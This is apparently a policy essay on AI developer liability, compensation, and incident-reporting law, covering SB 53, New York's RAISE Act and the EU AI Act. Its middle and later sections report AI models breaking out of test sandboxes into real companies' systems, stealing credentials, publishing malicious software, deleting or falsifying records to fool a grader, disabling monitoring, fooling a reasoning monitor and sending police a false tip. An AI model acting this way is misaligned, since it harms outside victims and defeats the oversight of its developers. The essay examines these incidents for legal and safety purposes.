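The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whoever deploys an AI as if they had done what the AI did, even in criminal law. One commenter objected that when a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but nobody would treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. The objection seems right, because the arguments about incentives and compensation support making companies pay, which does not require a criminal conviction.

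The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful work. A developer collects only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm. Kahn also mentions the risk to open-source AI and the possibility that AI companies would start competing with their own customers. The industry is divided about liability. OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois on AI catastrophes, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*.

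Supporters have several replies. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute applies only to catastrophic harm, so it would not affect most everyday uses. Lior would return to negligence once developers have worked out which precautions are sensible. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving code away does not excuse carelessness, just as charities are no longer exempt from liability for injuring people. This is a good argument for applying negligence law to open-source developers, but it does not show that they should pay when they were careful. Since 1985, strict product liability has not stopped companies from making cars and medicines in Europe. That offers some reassurance, but most of those companies have had the development-risk defence, which the broader proposals would remove.

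### Companies that cannot pay

Strict liability does little for a victim if the company has no money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If the sale raised only $20 million and the company had no other assets, its creditors would get at most 40 cents on the dollar on average.

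Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company is worth. Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million. A developer worth $100 billion could pay only 1 per cent of the damage, so its expected liability is $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend $5 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, although society would gain if it did.

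Gabriel Weil proposes a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some risks are uninsurable, in the sense that no company or insurer could pay for the harm. Weil would charge for such a risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals it. In the example, $9.9 million of the expected harm is missing from the developer's calculation. If the release also has a 1 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident through the same weakness, the court would add

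$9.9 million ÷ 0.01 = $990 million

to the compensation for that accident. On average, the developer would then face the full expected harm.

The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage and exposed a weakness that could cause far more. But the court would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation.

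Compulsory insurance would ensure that money for compensation is available before the first accident. Most countries require drivers to insure their cars, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires insurance for American nuclear power plants. An insurer could also charge a careless developer more. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers may have less influence over their customers' behaviour than people hope, that they normally cap what they will pay, and that they may refuse to cover risks this uncertain.

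Some insurers are already moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Lior doubts that exclusions will spread widely, because businesses now use AI for so many things. According to a report that Douglas cites, more than 90 per cent of insurers' AI exposure is currently in policies that neither include nor exclude AI. Lior expects insurers to rewrite their policies only after a very large loss.

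If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban the activity. Some supporters of strict liability would accept such a ban for the most dangerous models, arguing that a developer should not impose a risk on strangers that no insurer will take. But insurers can also refuse a risk because they have no data, which is a poor reason to ban a useful product. In the nuclear industry, each plant instead buys what cover it can, and after a serious accident at any plant, all the operators contribute to a common fund. A similar fund would give AI developers a good reason to check one another's safeguards, but each would have to contribute much more because there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors.

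The EU's Directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance. It allows but does not require member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, that compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent. If the French company went bankrupt and the American developer proved that its model was not defective, the translator's €22,500 would depend on whether France had such a scheme.

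## Anthropic's models on outside systems, and the duty to look for harm and tell those affected

Compensation schemes help only people who know that something has happened to them. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Neither of the two it could initially reach had noticed. In October, it told the Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false tip about a murder. In both cases, the people affected depended on Anthropic to search its own records and tell them what it found.

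### The search in July

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Staff saw signs of trouble on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had found three break-ins across six runs, the earliest dating from April.

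All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. Claude had to retrieve a hidden flag, as in OpenAI's test, and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

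In one case, a real company shared the fictional target's name, and Claude took credentials from it and got into a database. In another, Claude published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, Claude broke into a company with no connection to the exercise and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

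Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27, and the public on July 30. By July 30 it had reached two of the organisations, which were working with it on repairs. Anthropic also informed the operators of the software library, whose security systems had removed the malicious software after about an hour.

### A fourth break-in and a corrected account

The first search used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, but the agents missed some. Anthropic's staff came across these in August while gathering files for an outside investigation by METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 and said it had notified everyone affected.

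The company also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that the real systems were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied on the models' own statements for such a strong claim. Staff had since rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, mostly carried on even when the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

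In July, Anthropic had also pointed out that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, and listed this among the differences from OpenAI's incident. But in most of the reruns, that model continued the attack. The September summary adds that one of the models deleted records, which the July report does not mention.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious events. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House, notified each agency and withheld the names of the organisations, partly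 at their request.

The Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly about a false tip from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on the police department's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

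*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, two days before it published its report. That was 81 days after the tip. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the police's anger at not hearing about it for months. The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The department reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Its officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026).

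| Event | Date | Anthropic found it | Those affected heard | The public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins | From April 2026 | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| False tip | July 18, 2026 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |

The police's criticism covers both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and any delay in then telling them. If staff found it in early October, the main fault was weak monitoring, but if they found it in August, they left a false statement with the police for weeks. The spam filter doesn't excuse such a delay, because the police discovered that it had caught the tip only after Anthropic contacted them. Until then, Anthropic couldn't have known that detectives weren't following it up.

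Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the disclosure to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

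### Keeping records and searching them

A firm can find old incidents only if it still has the records. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, so a company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days would never have found it. Storage costs money, but for tests run without safeguards, keeping records for a year or more seems a small burden compared with the possible harm.

Someone also has to read them. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admitted that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for rare events. If a firm reviews a random share *s* of its runs, and *n* of them contain a break-in, the chance of seeing at least one is

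1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

The July search found six such runs. A review of 1 per cent of the runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and even a review of 10 per cent would probably have missed them all.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the search was thorough, because finding four out of four is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a search that misses about half of such incidents.

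Another problem is that one Claude model was checking the work of others. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Network logs are a useful check because they record which machines a model contacted, whatever it wrote about them. But they may not reveal a false tip, since the police website worked as its owners intended. A search therefore has to cover false statements and unwanted submissions as well as break-ins.

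### Preserving the evidence

Once a firm finds an incident, it should keep the transcripts, the network logs and the exact version of the model. Anthropic could not have rerun the incidents, or corrected its July account, if it had deleted the models involved. The records may contain credentials and personal data that the model took. The firm should not delete this material at once, because doing so could destroy the best evidence of what happened, but it should restrict access to it and tell the victim what it holds.

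American law gives only partial support here. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. A federal court can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that routinely deletes its logs before anyone expects a lawsuit will usually escape this penalty. A legal minimum for keeping logs would be more effective.

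### Stopping the activity and telling people

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests as soon as it suspected a problem, while OpenAI's on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue in June. Anthropic's approach is clearly better for tests, which a company can usually repeat later at modest cost. Shutting down a product over one ambiguous log entry would be harder to justify if hospitals were using it.

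The developer should notify victims next. Stolen credentials are dangerous until their owner replaces them, so even the three days that Anthropic took in July, which included a weekend, could have mattered. In the first notice, the developer can list which systems the model entered, when, and what it took or changed, without explaining the model's behaviour. For Philadelphia, a single sentence identifying the false tip would have been enough.

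It is less clear that a developer has a general legal duty to send such a notice, apart from any statutory deadlines. State data breach laws mostly place the duty to inform individuals on the organisation that holds their data. When an AI agent breaks into that organisation's systems, the organisation can't warn anyone if it hasn't noticed the break-in. But under an old rule in American negligence law, people who create a danger, even innocently, must take reasonable care to prevent further harm. A driver who leaves an obstruction on a dark road, for example, may have to warn other drivers. Courts developed the rule for physical dangers, but the reasoning also suits stolen credentials, because the developer may be the only one who knows about the danger.

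Telling the public lets other companies look for the same problem. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, then urged other developers to check their records. Victims have good reasons to remain anonymous, but without their names outsiders cannot easily verify a claim of minimal impact. Anthropic's agreement with METR may partly solve this. It initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from staff. METR had much narrower access at OpenAI.

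The July report was useful even though parts of it were wrong, because it warned other companies six weeks earlier than if Anthropic had waited for the full analysis. Anthropic could have avoided most of the later corrections by describing what the models did without making claims about what they believed.

### Correcting the cause

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the models' tendency to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, but it could still add safeguards that do not depend on knowing the cause. By August 31 it had introduced a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also set rules for outside testers, who must check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task is possible, and state which systems the model may access. Testers should preferably tell the model not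 to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no internet access, because the latter may turn out to be false.

Training alone would not have been enough. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models behaved harmfully about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but 30 per cent is far too high for a company to rely on a model's good judgement.

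The August rules on internet access applied to cybersecurity tests, but the Philadelphia tip came from an ordinary web task. Anthropic did not announce the wider suspension of live access until October. After the July discovery, Anthropic would have been sensible to ask which other tests, including those that didn't involve hacking, could affect strangers.

### Does disclosure cost more than silence?

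A firm that searches and tells the victims will often face more claims than one that does neither, because people rarely sue over a break-in they don't know about. Suppose that an incident would cost the firm *D* in compensation if the victim knew who was responsible, and that the victim has a chance *q* of finding out without the firm's help. If the law adds a penalty *F* for staying silent, silence becomes the more expensive choice when

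*q* × (*D* + *F*) > *D*.

With invented figures of $1 million for *D* and 5 per cent for *q*, the penalty would have to exceed $19 million. If outside inspections raised *q* to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. The calculation leaves out some benefits of disclosure. An early warning can reduce the damage, and customers and regulators may trust a candid company more. But a company that thinks mainly about lawsuits still has a reason not to look for harm.

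Hiding a known incident is risky, but a company that never looks for incidents has nothing comparable to hide. In 2016, hackers took data on about 57 million of Uber's users and drivers. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. By then, Uber had paid $148 million to settle with the states.

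A firm's report on an incident can help a claimant show carelessness, although investigating afterwards does not prove that the firm foresaw the incident. Anthropic wrote in July that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs live might have prevented the break-ins. The usual rule against using later repairs to prove negligence often does not cover the investigation itself. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to hear about tests that a manufacturer had run after a crash. Some companies have their lawyers direct the investigation in the hope of keeping it confidential, but this can fail. In 2020, a court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. Such rulings help victims, but they also encourage companies to write less down.

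Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A firm would have less to fear from its own records, but it would gain even more by staying unidentified, because it would have to pay whenever a victim traced the harm to it.

A better remedy would be to treat a developer as knowing whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. American product safety rules already use a similar standard to determine whether a company should have reported a dangerous product. Since the disclosures of July 2026, a developer that runs hacking tests can hardly claim it had no reason to check its records. A regulator would still need a way to find firms that had not checked, such as random outside audits.

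The law could also reduce fines for firms that come forward. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, unless the violation caused serious harm. This seems a good model for AI, provided that victims keep their full right to compensation, since they shouldn't lose money to encourage companies to report.

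Protecting the investigation itself is harder to justify. American law prevents people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a damages claim, but lets them use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let a victim rely on the developer's timeline but not on its analysis of why the model acted as it did. The rule is reasonable in aviation because an independent expert can often examine the wreckage. With an AI model, the developer may be the only one able to rerun the incident, so the rule should apply only if the victim's experts can also use the preserved model.

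## The incident-reporting laws that the Hugging Face intrusion did not trigger

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 already required AI developers to report their most dangerous incidents to the state. State officials decided that the law did not cover the intrusion. The public found out because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. Companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

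### What SB 53 makes reportable

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
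2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

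The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

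Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, but only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the law if they ignore it.

### Did the intrusion qualify?

Nothing public suggests that the intrusion physically hurt anyone or that the agents took OpenAI's weights. That rules out the reporting categories for tampering with weights and for injury through loss of control. SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblower protections covers tampering with weights that damages property, so the legislature evidently could have included property damage in the reporting duty but did not.

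The intrusion met part of the definition of a catastrophe, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had evaded their developer's control. But the definition also sets a minimum scale of harm, and rebuilding some machines and replacing stolen keys presumably cost far less than $1 billion.

The remaining category is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of this category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each one uncertain. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They may have just used every means available to finish the task, and exploiting a software flaw is not in itself deception.

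METR's August findings strengthened the case that the agents had engaged in deception, because some had falsified records, though apparently only in small trials. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the grader, and a grader that scores a test is not obviously part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", as the sandbox certainly is.

The exemption for evaluations is less of an obstacle because it probably does not apply. OpenAI did not run ExploitGym to make its models deceive the company or attack a real business.

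Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because the harm was limited and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. One could answer that hundreds of agents organised themselves, took over live servers and collected keys to other companies' services, which could plausibly be an early stage of something much worse. But the statute requires that the way the model deceives its developer demonstrate the increased risk, and OpenAI could argue that the alarming part of the July incident was the hacking rather than the deception.

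On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain which element was missing.

Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. Arnold and Llerena's doubt fit the evidence better than his firm answer. Given what is now public, Snow's conclusion is probably still right because of the catastrophic risk element, but a court could reasonably disagree.

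OpenAI's October disclosure about internal agents that could disable monitoring might fit the deception category better. If the agents deceptively disabled monitoring during ordinary work, the main dispute would be over how much catastrophic risk their behavior demonstrated.

### The supposed exemption for tests

Some press accounts explain more simply why the law did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and that it covers only death, injury and catastrophe. Mission Local also described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

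The text does not support this, because the exemption appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. If researchers try to get a model to disable its own monitor and it does, they have nothing to report. But if a model in a hacking test deceives its developer to get past the monitor, the exemption does not apply. If a model escaped from any test and killed someone, the developer would have to report it. Developers must also say whether an incident involved internal use, which suggests that the legislature expected some reports about models that nobody outside the company was using.

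Even if the law had applied, it would have added little in July. OpenAI and Hugging Face realized on July 20 that they were investigating the same event, so a report would have been due by August 4. OpenAI described the event publicly on July 21, in more detail than the law requires. The gap in the law probably matters more when a company does not want to disclose an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

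State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested. The intrusion fits that definition much better, since the definition doesn't require deception, but OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

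### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
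| EU AI Act, Article 55, enforceable since August 2026 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | A serious incident involving a system used in, for example, hiring or medical devices | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Set by each member state |

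Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Another intrusion like July's would therefore raise the same doubts in New York, even though the state will get its reports sooner. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, and an auditor might find incidents that a developer overlooked or dismissed as minor.

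The EU's definition is broader. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious injury to one person is enough, and the definition does not require deception. It does not mention hacking, but a break-in could qualify if it seriously harmed property or violated people's data rights.

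The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, two for disruption to critical infrastructure and ten for a death. After the first report, developers send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 matters less for now because it covers companies that provide high-risk systems, and the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

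OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. One weakness is that the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some of the agents in the July intrusion ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. If all had run on the unreleased research model, OpenAI would have had a better argument that the Act did not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from tests.

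A European Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' activity on the software library RubyGems in May. OpenAI also did not report that agents had used a German-language website as a message board. The company says that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. That seems likely, though the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be, and these two may not qualify.

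Neither American federal law nor UK law imposes a comparable duty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's rules.

The penalties also differ. For a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

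### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Robotaxi companies in California have worked under much stricter rules. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash within a day and send an update after ten days. Both reports left out the dragging. Cruise staff also met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash. The department said the staff did not show it the part of the video with the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings with officials but had internet problems, and that they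 had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing safety and misrepresentation. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over its incomplete reports. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

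The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size, but the suspension took its driverless cars off California's roads. The state has no equivalent power over frontier developers, which do not need a permit to train a model or test it internally. It was also easy to tell that Cruise had to report, because a car had been in a crash, which was enough without anyone having to decide whether it demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe.

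Regulators could check Cruise's story against a video and an injured witness. After an AI incident, the developer may hold the only complete record, so the law needs to punish incomplete reports at least as firmly. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, or whether the developer follows its own safety framework. A developer that left an embarrassing detail out of its account of a small break-in might not violate the ban.

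### Reporting before anyone is hurt

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, Zaheed Kara recommends requiring developers to report near misses. Arnold and Llerena also want reports before harm occurs. They argue that the present law gets the order wrong, because a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until someone has investigated. Under their proposal, deception or loss of control would still be a sufficient reason to report, but neither would be necessary.

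OpenAI's timeline is good evidence for this proposal. If the law had required a report of the activity that on-call staff traced on June 27, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, a day after the attack began.

A report might not have prevented the attack. An emergency agency with little expertise in AI might have filed it away and done nothing. The main benefit could have been inside OpenAI, where someone would have had to write down what the agents had done and might have connected it with the forbidden internet access that another team had noticed in May.

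Short deadlines can also take time away from fixing the problem, because the people best able to write the report are usually the ones working on the fix. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a fuller account after the company has dealt with the incident. The EU's Code of Practice already works this way. Under SB 53, a developer may amend its report, but a company that discovered in September that its July account was wrong would not have to correct it.

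A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little good if nobody is looking for incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic detected in late September the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have started for more than two months. A reporting law therefore also needs a duty to monitor or search for incidents, and Kara would also specify which data developers must keep.

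### Covering models that nobody has released

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

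OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web quotes a cynical interpretation from Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, in which OpenAI gets to advertise how frighteningly good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for restraining them. OpenAI's motives matter less than its wording, which would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but little else.

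The federal government has published a broader definition. In October, three agencies issued voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Comparing the definitions with actual events shows how much depends on the wording:

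| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's wording | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take over the company's own software store in June | Probably not | Doubtful | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website instead of a practice copy | No | No | Probably |
| An Anthropic model sends the Philadelphia police a false tip | No | No | Doubtful |

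The false tip is a doubtful case even under the federal guidance, because Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on web pages, so the model may not have broken any limit. A definition based only on control can therefore miss harm to outsiders, while the June warning falls outside a definition based only on harm. A better law would require a report for either loss of control or harm, above some minimum level of seriousness.

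On September 18, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which directed a state agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. One was a new definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), named the Hugging Face attack as an example. The order itself could not change the definition.

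Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but this is only partly true of incident reporting. The statute requires an annual review of the three definitions that determine which models and companies it covers, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. It also doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services rewrite that definition by regulation. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard is at least roughly as strict.

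The recommendations appeared on November 18. They include expanded incident reporting and independent testing both during training and after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to pass them into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

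### Powers to find out more

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, defends the general approach of SB 53. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they regulate too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by generating evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that public bodies can check.

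The argument is sensible, but it depends on the evidence reaching the state. When agents carried out the first publicly known attack of this kind, the official channel did not require a single sentence from OpenAI. Singer and colleagues accept that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One member of the writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.)

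A short description of an incident is rarely enough. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first statement left open, including how strong the sandbox was, whether there were earlier warnings and how long detection took. The August reports answered many of them, but only because OpenAI chose to publish and invite METR.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives, but gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. The attorney general can issue subpoenas and has done so, though a law enforcement investigation may come too late to help other developers fix the same weakness.

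According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the EU's AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and sent both companies formal requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office can fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, much as American authorities punished Cruise.

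But Kara points out that even the EU does not require an independent investigation. He recommends one after any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, and would also require developers to plan repairs and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. An investigation would be most useful for finding out what staff knew and why they let the tests continue, which METR could not investigate. It would also be expensive, so it should have a higher threshold than a report.

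The reporting rules for internal models also have a gap. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer assessments or do them badly. The attorney general can already sue a large developer that does not follow its own published framework, which must address models that get around oversight. The developer writes that framework, however, which limits what may otherwise be a more promising way to enforce SB 53 after an intrusion than arguing about deception.

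### Too many reports, and reports that help the other side

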